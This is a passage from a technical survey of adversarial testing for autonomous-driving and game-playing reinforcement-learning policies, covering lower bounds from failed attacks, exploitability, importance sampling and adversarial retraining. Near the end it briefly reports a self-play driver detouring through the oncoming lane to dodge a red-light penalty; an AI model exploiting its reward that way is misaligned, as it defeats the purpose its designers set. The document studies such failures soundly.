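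At three kinds of junction, an adversary trained with ordinary PPO caused crashes in 21.6, 7.3 and 2.2 per cent of runs. The basic reward was only for crashes, which gave plain PPO little to learn from. The full method adds curiosity and an estimate of the driver's expected performance in each situation, and it raised the crash rates to 83.4, 23.8 and 46.0 per cent. The estimate alone made almost no difference, so most of the gain came with curiosity.

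These figures show that curiosity helps an adversary find a way to crash the driver, but not that it finds several. As evidence of variety, Cai and colleagues show that the driver's actions covered a wider range, but that doesn't necessarily mean more faults. Humeniuk and colleagues measure variety more directly by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. They do this because a count of unique failures can be high even if most are variations on one pattern. In their tests, the main patterns were lane changes without enough room, failure to brake for a slowing car, and cutting in too close ahead of another car.

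A curiosity bonus shrinks as situations become familiar, and the adversary may then keep causing whichever crash earns the most reward. Testers should therefore save crashes throughout training, because the final adversary may no longer produce most of them.

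## Does a failed attack show that the policy is safe?

If an adversary never makes the driving policy crash, the policy may be safe, or the adversary may have learned badly. The crash count alone can't distinguish the two. Testers can still draw conclusions from a failed attack, but much weaker ones than from a successful attack.

### A lower bound on the worst case

Let F(α) be the probability that the driver fails in an episode against adversary α. The worst case is the highest F that any adversary can reach. If the reward counts only failures, an adversary that reaches it is a best response. A learned adversary can equal a best response but can't beat it:

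F(learned adversary) ≤ F(best response)

An adversary's success rate is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case failure rate. If the adversary makes the driver crash in 5 per cent of episodes, the worst-case rate is at least 5 per cent. If it causes no crashes, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any policy.

The measured failure rate can be lower than the worst case for three reasons: the testers forbade the behaviour that would have worked, the adversary didn't learn the best behaviour allowed, or the driver was lucky in the test episodes. Suppose an unrestricted road user could make the driver fail in 30 per cent of episodes, the best adversary within the testers' limits in 20 per cent, and the trained adversary in 5 per cent. If the driver then fails in 4 of 100 test episodes, the testers observe only the 4 per cent, which is 26 points below the worst case. The limits account for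 10 of those points, imperfect learning for 15 and chance for 1.

In STARS, Liu and colleagues tested the same PPO-trained driver against one attacker and against three. At merging lanes, the single attacker never made the driver crash, while three attackers succeeded in 4.2 per cent of attempts. The driver therefore had a weakness that the single attacker failed to find. A better-trained single attacker might have found it, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole difference.

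Imperfect learning is easiest to recognise when one adversary has all of another's options and more. Extra options can't make a best response worse, because it can ignore them. In the tests by Kuutti and colleagues, a lead car with a speed range of 12–35 m/s could do everything that a car with a range of 12–30 m/s could, yet it caused about a fifth fewer crashes with the imitation-trained follower. The length of training also matters, since in one speed range their stronger follower first crashed only near the end of training.

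Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used PPO to train a network that controlled the eight vehicles closest to the driver on a three-lane highway, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The network failed to raise the crash rate. They then trained it again with the same reward, but kept only the data from critical moments, when a crash within about a second was possible. This removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. In one, three vehicles surrounded the driver. Testers who had tried only the first method would have reported a failed attack, even though the driver had serious weaknesses.

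*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an early study of adversaries for rare failures, notes that when failures are rare, the adversary has little signal to learn from. The test therefore becomes weaker as the driver becomes safer, and testers are most likely to get an uninformative result of zero failures from the drivers they most want to approve.

Chance can also push the measured rate above the true worst case. Suppose testers train 20 adversaries, each with a true success rate of 1 per cent, and run each for 100 episodes. There is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of them causes three or more crashes. If the testers report only the best adversary's result, their "lower bound" will probably be at least three times the true rate. They can avoid this by measuring that adversary's success rate again in new episodes.

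### What a thousand safe episodes show

Suppose the testers stop training the adversary, run it for 1,000 new episodes and observe no failures. By the same calculation used earlier for miles driven without a death, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that this adversary succeeds in less than about 0.3 per cent of episodes. After *n* episodes without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

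The survey by Corso and colleagues uses a looser formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the chance that the failure probability is *p* or more after N episodes without a failure:

2 · exp(−2Np²)

With 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the inequality gives a limit of 4.3 per cent instead of 0.3. Reaching 0.3 per cent would take about 205,000 episodes. It needs so many because it has to hold for common events as well as rare ones. Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian approach, in which the testers start with a belief about the failure probability and update it after each episode. If they start by treating every probability as equally likely, they again get a limit of about 0.3 per cent.

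Each calculation assumes independent episodes and an adversary that no longer changes. In the narrowest speed range, the stronger follower in Kuutti and colleagues' tests completed five training runs, or 12,500 episodes, without a crash. Dividing 3 by 12,500 would give a limit of 0.024 per cent, but that limit would not apply to any particular adversary, because the adversaries were learning throughout. The smallest headway in each episode stayed near the intended two seconds. This may mean that the follower was very careful, or that the adversaries never came close enough to causing a crash to learn anything useful.

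The limit of 0.3 per cent also does not apply to other adversaries. If each training run has a probability of 0.1 of finding a particular failure mode, five runs will all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and the testers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

In practice, they don't know the figure of 0.1, but they can work backwards from the five failures. If a run would find a fault with probability *r*, five runs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)⁵, which is below 5 per cent only if *r* is greater than 0.45. So five failed runs are good evidence only against faults that nearly half of runs would find. Running each of the five adversaries for a million episodes wouldn't change this, because it would only measure the same five adversaries more precisely.

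### Exploitability

Game theorists have an exact measure of worst-case weakness in zero-sum games. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ, and let *v* be the score that an optimal policy can guarantee. The *exploitability* of π is

v − min over all σ of u(π, σ)

The exploitability of a policy π is how much worse π does against a best response than an optimal policy would. For a pair of policies, researchers usually average what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

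In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. An adversary that alternates between paper and rock averages 0.125, and one that always plays scissors averages −0.25. The policy would look half as exploitable as it is if tested only against the first adversary, and not exploitable at all if tested only against the second.

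In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues extended this measure to games too large for an exact calculation. Other researchers had calculated it exactly for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues freeze the policy and train an approximate best response that combines search with a neural network. The search uses the frozen policy to predict the opponent's moves, much as the later KataGo adversary did.

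The first test used an opponent that played limit hold'em at random, for which the exact value was known. The method reached 90 per cent of that value, while an older method with hand-written poker rules reached 65 per cent. The measured gap therefore depends on the attacker, even when the opponent is very weak.

They then attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, which differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. The first version won 23 per cent of its games against the second. But the adversary won about 40 per cent against the second version and about 20 per cent against the first, so the stronger player looked more exploitable.

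Next, the adversary trained in stages against AlphaZero, which simulated one continuation per move at first, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. The adversary's success rate rose to about 90 per cent.

An adversary has to win more than half its games to reveal a weakness in a Go player, so one that wins 20 or 40 per cent hasn't shown any. Testers who had stopped at those earlier results could have concluded that both versions of the player were sound, although adversaries trained on a better schedule could beat both.

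Timbers and colleagues conclude from the figures of 20 and 40 per cent that the first version was less exploitable. This doesn't follow, because both figures are lower bounds and may be far below the true values. The first version may have been harder for an adversary to learn to exploit. Liu and colleagues' ranking of four drivers by attack success rate has the same problem. Their PPO-trained driver had the lowest rates, but a better adversary might change the order.

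The difficulty of finding a weakness is still worth measuring. Timbers and colleagues compared two policies for Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. One always folded, and the other came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped after seven iterations. The two were almost equally exploitable (1 and 1.01), but the adversary took longer to learn to beat the second. If real opponents have few chances to practise, a weakness that takes long training to find may matter less.

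### Why an adversary's success rate is not a crash rate

The opposite mistake is to treat an adversary's success rate as the driver's crash rate on the road. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested a driver in simulated highway traffic in which some vehicles made adversarial moves. The driver averaged 0.046 accidents per 400-metre test, or one every 5.4 miles, compared with one every 1.54 million miles in ordinary simulated traffic.

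Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- *Falsification* means finding any sequence of events that makes the driver fail.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failure with the highest probability in ordinary traffic.
- *Failure probability estimation* means finding the total probability of all failures.

Most of the adversaries described so far do falsification, and adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, but neither gives the total probability of failure. Suppose one cut-in makes the driver crash and has a probability of 4 in a million. The driver also crashes after any of 1,000 slightly different braking manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The cut-in is the most likely failure, but the braking manoeuvres add up to 100 in a million, so fixing the driver's response to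 the cut-in would prevent less than 4 per cent of the crashes.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can prove that a driver always behaves correctly, because "correctly" is too hard to define. For example, running a red light might be correct if the car is escaping an out-of-control truck. The paper therefore proposes estimating the probability that the driver gets too close to a collision in normal traffic instead.

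### Converting crashes into a probability

*Importance sampling* lets testers cause crashes deliberately and still estimate how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. Let x be everything the other road users do in an episode, and p(x) its probability in ordinary traffic. Let fail(x) be 1 if the driver fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

P = Σ p(x) · fail(x), summed over all x

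The direct way to estimate P is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. If P is 0.00002, this takes about 5 million episodes for a standard error of 10 per cent. Instead, the testers can draw episodes from another distribution q(x), in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · fail(x)

This is now an average over episodes drawn from q, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). With N episodes, the estimate is

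P̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(x_i) · fail(x_i)

For example, suppose another car cuts in once in 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the driver crashes after one cut-in out of ten. The true probability of a crash in an episode is then 0.0001. The testers make the car cut in half the time, so each cut-in has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 episodes they can expect about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which gives a weighted estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the same as the true probability.

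An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The driver's policy and the simulator's physics are the same under p and q, so they cancel, and the testers can compute the weight without access to the driver's code.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, only if q(x) is above zero for every possible failure. Many trained adversaries don't meet this condition. For example, a DDPG or TD3 actor without added noise always takes the same action in a given state, so every other action has a probability of zero.

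### Half the truth, with a small error bar

Suppose a driver has two failure modes, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00001, so the true failure probability is 0.00002. The testers' q produces only failures of type A, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every episode then ends in a failure with a weight of exactly 0.00001. The estimate is 0.00001, half the true value, and it has zero variance, so running more episodes doesn't change it.

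Giving B a tiny probability satisfies the condition but hardly helps, because the estimate is correct only on average over many tests, and almost every individual test gets it wrong. Suppose q(B) is one in 10 million and each test runs 10,000 episodes. In 999 tests out of 1,000, B never appears and the estimate is half the true probability. In the remaining test, B appears once with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.0000001 = 100, which adds 0.01 to the estimate, 500 times the true probability.

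Corso and colleagues note that large weights are a sign of a badly chosen q. But here the testers would see no large weight until B appeared.

This happens in practice. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, simulated a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall left or right, and the probability of a fall is about 0.00002. They ran each method ten times, with 50,000 episodes per run.

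| Method | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random simulation | −39% | ±99 points |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | ±5 points |
| Reinforcement learning | −41% | ±28 points |
| SPAIS (their own method) | −4% | ±6 points |

The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts q towards the failures it has found, produced falls in only one direction. Its estimates agreed closely with each other but were about half the true value. Ordinary simulation would produce only one fall in 50,000 episodes on average, so its estimates varied enormously, but testers could at least tell from the variation not to trust them.

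SPAIS lets q depend on the current state and trains it to match the whole distribution of failures. Its training objective heavily penalises a q that leaves out possible failures, a penalty that an ordinary adversary lacks. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that estimation often needs a q that covers several failure modes. That paper introduced the reinforcement learning method in the table. In Delecki and colleagues' test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method's estimates averaged only 9 per cent of the true probability, with a spread of 10 percentage points.

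### Estimating crash rates in traffic

In traffic, the sampling distribution q has to cover the actions of many vehicles over many steps, so the importance weights can become extremely uneven. Feng and colleagues' 2021 method avoids this by having background vehicles follow behaviour learned from recorded human driving and letting at most one of them depart from it at any moment.

To choose that vehicle, the program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash, while braking has a probability of 0.01 and a 0.2 per cent chance. The products are 0.0001 and 0.00002, so the cut-in gets five sixths of the adversarial probability and braking gets one sixth. The program then mixes the two kinds of behaviour:

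q = ε · natural probability + (1 − ε) · adversarial probability

With ε = 0.5, the vehicle cuts in about 42 per cent of the time, and each cut-in has a weight of about 0.0024. Because q is never less than half the natural probability, no manoeuvre can have a weight above 2 at a single step. This limit matters because the program estimates the chance of a crash using a stand-in for the driver under test. If the stand-in can handle a manoeuvre that the real driver can't, the vehicles will still perform it sometimes, but no more often than in ordinary traffic, so a short test could easily miss it.

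To reach a set precision, the method needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million for one driver, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for another. It changed less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the driver. Its estimates also matched those from ordinary simulation for each of five accident types, which is good evidence that it hadn't missed a common failure mode.

The 2023 method replaces the fixed ε with a neural network that learns when a vehicle should attack. For each crash, the network receives a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. This trains it to make the estimate of the crash rate less variable, rather than to cause crashes. In one experiment, the driver crashed in 0.321 per cent of the accelerated tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulation (0.0000158 per cent). After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. The method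 needed an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulation.

Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on data from its own current policy. The crash rate rose during training, but the resulting estimate was too low, so a tester who compared the two versions by crash count would have chosen the wrong one. According to their analysis, the estimate was too low because the best data for this task come mostly from manoeuvres that the current policy rarely chooses.

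They then tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 and 117 tests. Reaching it with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so nobody can check these two estimates directly.

"Unbiased" here means that the result agrees with the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. In both studies, the background vehicles could brake at up to 4 m/s², while Kuutti and colleagues' lead car could brake at up to 6 m/s². If a driver crashes only when the car ahead brakes harder than 4 m/s², the estimated probability of that crash is zero. The 2021 traffic model was also based on daytime highway driving on dry roads, and Feng and colleagues leave weather to future work.

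*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly fits a statistical model that predicts where failures will occur, which reduces the number of simulations needed. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If one episode in ten brings the cars within 10 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 5 metres, and one in ten of those ends in contact, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The program mostly simulates continuations of the most dangerous episodes. Across several traffic rules, this method gave better estimates than random simulation and two kinds of importance sampling. It could still miss a crash that begins from a situation that looks safe, because the program may drop that episode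 early.

### What testers should report

A reader can interpret a success rate, including a rate of zero, only if the testers state:

- which version of the driver they tested, what it observed, and whether it stayed fixed
- what the adversary could observe and do, including the number of vehicles, the limits on their movements, the roads, the weather and the starting positions
- what counted as a failure, and which penalties the reward included
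- how long each adversary trained, how many independent runs there were, and how the success rate and near misses changed during training
- how many new episodes they ran after training, with the number of failures for each adversary and a confidence interval
- whether the same training method finds a known fault
- for an estimated crash rate, the model of ordinary traffic, the weights, and the failure modes that the sample contained

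*STA* (2026) is a partial example of this, although its adversary interferes with the driver's observations instead of driving another car. The paper reports that the adversary could observe the driver's actions but not its parameters, that each driver was frozen beforehand, and that the adversary trained for 800,000 steps. The tests took place in one simulated town with dense traffic and clear weather, and the adversary could attack at most 30 times in an episode of up to 50 steps. Because the paper reports the weather, readers can tell that a low collision rate in these tests would not measure how safely the driver handles rain.

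The best way to make a failed attack informative is to check whether the method finds a known fault, but testers seldom do this. They could take a copy of the policy, make it ignore cars that cut in from the left, and train adversaries against it as they did against the original. If 18 out of 20 runs find the planted fault, a failure to crash the original policy is fair evidence that it has no fault as easy to find as that one. If only 2 runs find it, testers learn very little about the original policy from the failed attack.

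## Does retraining against the adversary make the policy safer?

Once an adversary has learned to make a driving policy crash, researchers can unfreeze the policy and train it on those crashes. After this adversarial retraining, the policy can usually cope with the adversary it trained against. Results vary widely on whether it also becomes harder for other adversaries to crash, and some published retests can't be used to tell.

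### Attack, retrain, retest

The process is a loop. The testers freeze the driver and train an adversary against it. They then train the driver against that adversary, often with ordinary traffic mixed in. Finally, they freeze the new version and test it again.

Researchers usually describe the goal with a *minimax* objective:

max over θ of [ min over ψ of J(θ, ψ) ]

Here θ stands for the driver's parameters, ψ for the adversary's, and J for the driver's expected return. The inner minimum is the driver's return against its worst adversary, and the outer maximum selects the driver whose worst-case return is highest. Nobody can calculate the inner minimum for a large neural network, so the loop uses one trained adversary in place of the worst one.

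Suppose a driver can keep to the centre of its lane or to either edge, with these chances of a crash:

| | Cut-in from the left | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps to the centre | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Driver keeps to the right edge | 0 | 0.6 |
| Driver keeps to the left edge | 0.6 | 0 |

The driver starts in the centre, and an adversary learns to cut in from the left. Retraining against this adversary moves the driver to the right edge. The driver never crashes when retested with the same adversary, but its worst-case chance of a crash has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. A new adversary would learn to cut in from the right. Retraining against that one alone would move the driver to the left edge, and the cycle could continue indefinitely.

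If the driver meets both adversaries equally often during retraining, either edge gives an average of 0.3 and the centre gives 0.1. The driver then stays in the centre, which is the minimax solution.

### A retest with familiar adversaries

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, retrained two drivers with a framework called MAD-ARL. Both drivers used camera images to cross a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Sharif and Marijan used PPO to train two adversaries, each for 101 episodes against one of the frozen drivers. One adversary earned a reward for collisions and a much smaller one for leaving the road. The other earned only the reward for leaving the road.

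They then retrained both drivers for 306 episodes, separately with each adversary. The table gives each driver's average rate of collisions with other cars on a scale from 0 to 1, first driver first. Without an adversary, both rates were zero.

| Adversary rewarded for | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.39 |
| Leaving the road only | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.07 |

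Retraining with the collision-seeking adversary made both drivers collide more often, although their first collision came later. Sharif and Marijan explain that this adversary hit the drivers on purpose and usually left them no way to recover. The other adversary drove erratically but kept its distance, so the drivers could learn to avoid a crash. It had also caused more collisions before retraining, which left more room for improvement.

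The retest used the same adversaries as the retraining, so the fall from 0.55 to 0.08 may only show that the driver had learned to deal with one erratic car. Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice rather than from the adversary, since after retraining both drivers left their lane less often with an adversary present than they originally had without one. A third pair of drivers, retrained for 306 episodes in ordinary traffic, would have shown how much the adversary contributed.

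### What fresh adversaries find

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from *You Shall Not Pass*, the old adversary's win rate dropped from almost 90% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the old one had against the original runner.

The runner lost as many games to the new adversaries as to the old ones, but in a different way. The old adversaries made it fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had removed the runner's confusion and forced the adversary to obstruct it physically.

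Retraining only against the adversary also made the runner forget how to play against a normal opponent, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced the forgetting, but the normal opponent still won 57 per cent of games, up from just under half before retraining.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, ran a similar test on the imitation-trained follower from their earlier experiments. The follower has no reward of its own during retraining. It learns to minimise

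−L_π + λ · |a − a₀|

where L_π is the loss that the adversary's actor is trying to reduce. The follower therefore learns to do whatever makes the adversary's training go badly. In the second term, *a* is the follower's pedal command and a₀ is the command that the original follower would have given in the same situation. This term discourages the follower from forgetting how it used to drive, and λ sets its weight.

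In most versions, the adversaries kept learning during retraining, each in its own copy of the simulation. Kuutti and colleagues then froze the follower and trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. The collisions in the table are averages over these five runs, and the headways come from a separate test in ordinary traffic.

| Retraining | Collisions with fresh adversaries | First collision | Average headway in ordinary traffic |
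|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | episode 245 | 1.99 s |
| 1 fixed adversary, without the second term | 0 | none | 21.08 s |
| 1 fixed adversary | 2,490 | episode 3 | 3.30 s |
| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | episode 16 | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | episode 538 | 1.99 s |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | episode 532 | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | episode 1,146 | 1.99 s |
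| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | episode 775 | 1.99 s |

Retraining the follower against one fixed adversary tripled its collisions with new adversaries. The retrained follower also crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic, where the original had never crashed. Without the second term, the follower had no collisions and would rank best on collision count alone, but it avoided them only by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car in front.

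Retraining against 25 learning adversaries cut collisions by 90 per cent and hardly changed ordinary driving. Collisions were more frequent with 50 adversaries than with 25, perhaps because total retraining stayed the same, so each adversary had half as many episodes.

The figure of 78 includes the episodes in which the fresh adversaries were still learning. After their first success, they caused a crash in roughly 6 per cent of episodes, compared with 35 per cent against the original follower. Longer training might have raised both percentages. But the adversaries had the same training budget before and after the follower's retraining, so this is good evidence that the follower became harder to crash.

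### Why one adversary is too few

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that must walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that draws its action from a bell curve doesn't help much. The robot can still predict the wind and lean against it if the curve is narrow, and if the curve is wide, the gusts cancel out on average, so the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from either side.

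Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to train the robot against a population of adversaries, so that if it adapts too closely to one, another can exploit the change. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary at random, and only that adversary and the robot learn from the episode. The reward doesn't encourage the adversaries to differ, but they start from different random networks, which the researchers found sufficient.

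The experiments used simulated walking and hopping robots, and the adversary disturbed the robot's own movements instead of controlling another body. Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, then swapped adversaries between runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three did well against their own adversaries and those from other runs.

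The swap is more informative when a robot fails than when it succeeds, because the swapped adversaries had never trained against that robot. For the robots with three adversaries, each result is an average over three opponents, which could hide an opponent that often beats the robot. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the larger populations might have been weaker.

They therefore also tested the robots without an adversary after changing the friction on different parts of the body. The table gives the average reward.

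| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population made a large difference to the one-legged Hopper, but hardly any to the four-legged Ant. Hopper's performance generally declined with more than three adversaries. As in *ARC*, total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained less.

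### Retraining on recorded streets

Recent driving research starts from recorded traffic instead of an empty road. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used 500 scenes from Waymo's public data, 400 for training and 100 for testing. In each scene, a traffic-prediction network proposes 32 paths for one other car. The program compares these with the driver's five latest runs in that scene and selects the path with the highest value of

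P(path) · Σ P(run) · 0.99ᵏ

The sum covers the runs that would end in a collision, and *k* is the time step of the collision. The formula favours likely paths that would soon hit the driver. The other car follows the selected path without reacting, and the driver learns from the episode with TD3. Unlike the adversaries in the earlier experiments, this car doesn't learn by reinforcement, but its attacks change as the driver changes.

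Zhang and colleagues compared this with three other ways of training the same driver. Each cell gives the crash rate, followed by the average share of the route the driver completed.

| Traffic during training | Test in recorded traffic | Test with CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% / 72.9% | 43.3% / 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% / 62.4% | 30.3% / 56.7% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.2% / 68.9% | 37.0% / 63.5% |
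| CAT's attacks, updated during training | 13.4% / 72.5% | 28.2% / 67.6% |

Updating the attacks worked better than preparing them in advance. The fall from 43.3 to 28.2 per cent could partly reflect the policy's familiarity with CAT's style of attack, even though the test scenes were new. The fall from 19.9 to 13.4 per cent in recorded traffic is better evidence of safer driving, because CAT hadn't altered those scenes.

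*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* tests directly for familiarity. Its method, SAGE, blends a network that favours aggressive paths with one that favours realistic ones. During training, the attacks gradually become more aggressive and more frequent. The researchers then tested each driver on attacks from three different generators, with these crash rates:

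| Driver trained with | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 45.4% | 46.1% | 44% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 37% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% | 33% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 31% |

The driver trained with a given generator crashed less against it than the other drivers did. CAT training reduced the crash rate by almost 16 percentage points under CAT's own attacks, but by only about 7 under the others. SAGE training reduced it by 13 to 15 points under all three. SAGE's gradual increase in difficulty may explain why its benefit carried over, though the differences between the best drivers are small compared with the variation between runs.

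Tests of ADV-0, a 2026 method, found no such home advantage. ADV-0 repeatedly estimates which possible attacks would most reduce the current driver's return and trains the attacking network to prefer them (*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*). The crash rates below are averages over drivers trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Drivers trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Heuristic attacks |
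|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every test, including those with unfamiliar attacks. They also did better in dangerous scenes selected from real recordings, such as those where two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the surrounding traffic could react, the ADV-0 policies had a near miss in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83 per cent for policies trained with CAT and 90 per cent for those trained on recorded traffic. No adversary had produced the scenes, so familiarity with a generator can't explain the difference.

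Testing with several generators might still miss faults that a fresh adversary trained against the finished driver would find. CAT, for instance, can only choose among 32 paths that its prediction network rates as likely, while a fresh adversary could try other paths over thousands of episodes.

### Crashes that teach a driver to stop

In CAT's experiments, the driver trained with rule-based attacks had fewer crashes but completed 10 percentage points less of its route in recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues call this driver over-conservative. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to attacks that no driver could survive. If the driver crashes whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, every action gets the same large penalty, so the driver can't learn which is best.

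The retrained policy can still learn to avoid a situation altogether. Suppose the reward is 5 for crossing a junction, −10 for a crash, and 0 for waiting. If one crossing in ten ends in an unavoidable crash, the expected reward for crossing is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so the policy crosses. If the adversary causes an unavoidable crash in four crossings out of ten, the expected reward is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. The policy then learns to wait forever, which is optimal in training but useless on a real road.

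Mei and colleagues therefore look for the attack that lowers the driver's return most, subject to the condition

max over π of J(π, φ) ≥ δ

where φ is the scenario, π is any possible driving policy and δ is a minimum safe return. In other words, any crash must be avoidable. Since nobody can try every policy, they use a rule-based expert driver to build a set of preferred scenarios and train the attacking network to produce more like them.

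Their method, AlignADV, also matches the scenarios to the driver's current ability. A second network predicts how likely the driver is to succeed in each scenario, without running the simulation, and the program uses these predictions to focus on the driver's weaknesses. Compared with baseline methods, AlignADV needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps, and the driver had fewer collisions and completed more of its route in both normal and adversarial traffic.

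In the ADV-0 experiments, training went less well when the program always chose the harshest attack available than when it sometimes chose a milder one, probably because the harshest attacks overwhelmed the driving policy early on. Almost random attacks didn't work well either, because they rarely exposed a weakness.

### Learning from copies of itself

Self-play is an alternative that needs no adversary. Every car runs the same policy and contributes to its training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained drivers this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 cars per episode in an area 200 metres square. The program varied the weight each car gave to collisions, red lights and comfort, so some avoided a crash above all else while others largely ignored the risk.

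The cars can be reckless, but none of them earns a reward for making another crash. A fault that appears only when another driver is trying to cause a crash may therefore never come up in training. The policy also practises with drivers that respond as it would. On a narrow road, two copies might learn a habit of one giving way, and the policy might then fail with a driver that doesn't share the habit. Researchers can check for this with *cross-play*, in which a policy drives among others that it didn't train with. Vinitsky and colleagues applied the same idea to opponents when they swapped adversaries.

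Sisask and colleagues were inspired by Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. That figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so it doesn't show how the policy would cope with unfamiliar drivers. Gigaflow also achieved driving scores of 92 to 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, where the other cars follow the simulator's own rules. The better of Sisask and colleagues' two drivers at completing routes, a transformer network, scored only 17 to 29.

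One of the driver's failures looks like misplaced reliance on another car. The driver pulled out to pass a vehicle while the other car was approaching. Both braked in time, but neither then moved out of the way, so they stayed there. Other failures were unrelated to cooperation. In some cases, the driver went around a red stop line in the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty for crossing it. Sisask and colleagues also suspect that some tight turns were unlike anything on the training map.

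Despite the low scores, the transformer collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It had 15 collisions with them across the three benchmarks, and at least some were the other car's fault. Self-play can evidently teach a driver to avoid most crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, but KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack is a reason not to assume that such a driver is also safe against an adversary.

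### A smaller weakness or a different one?

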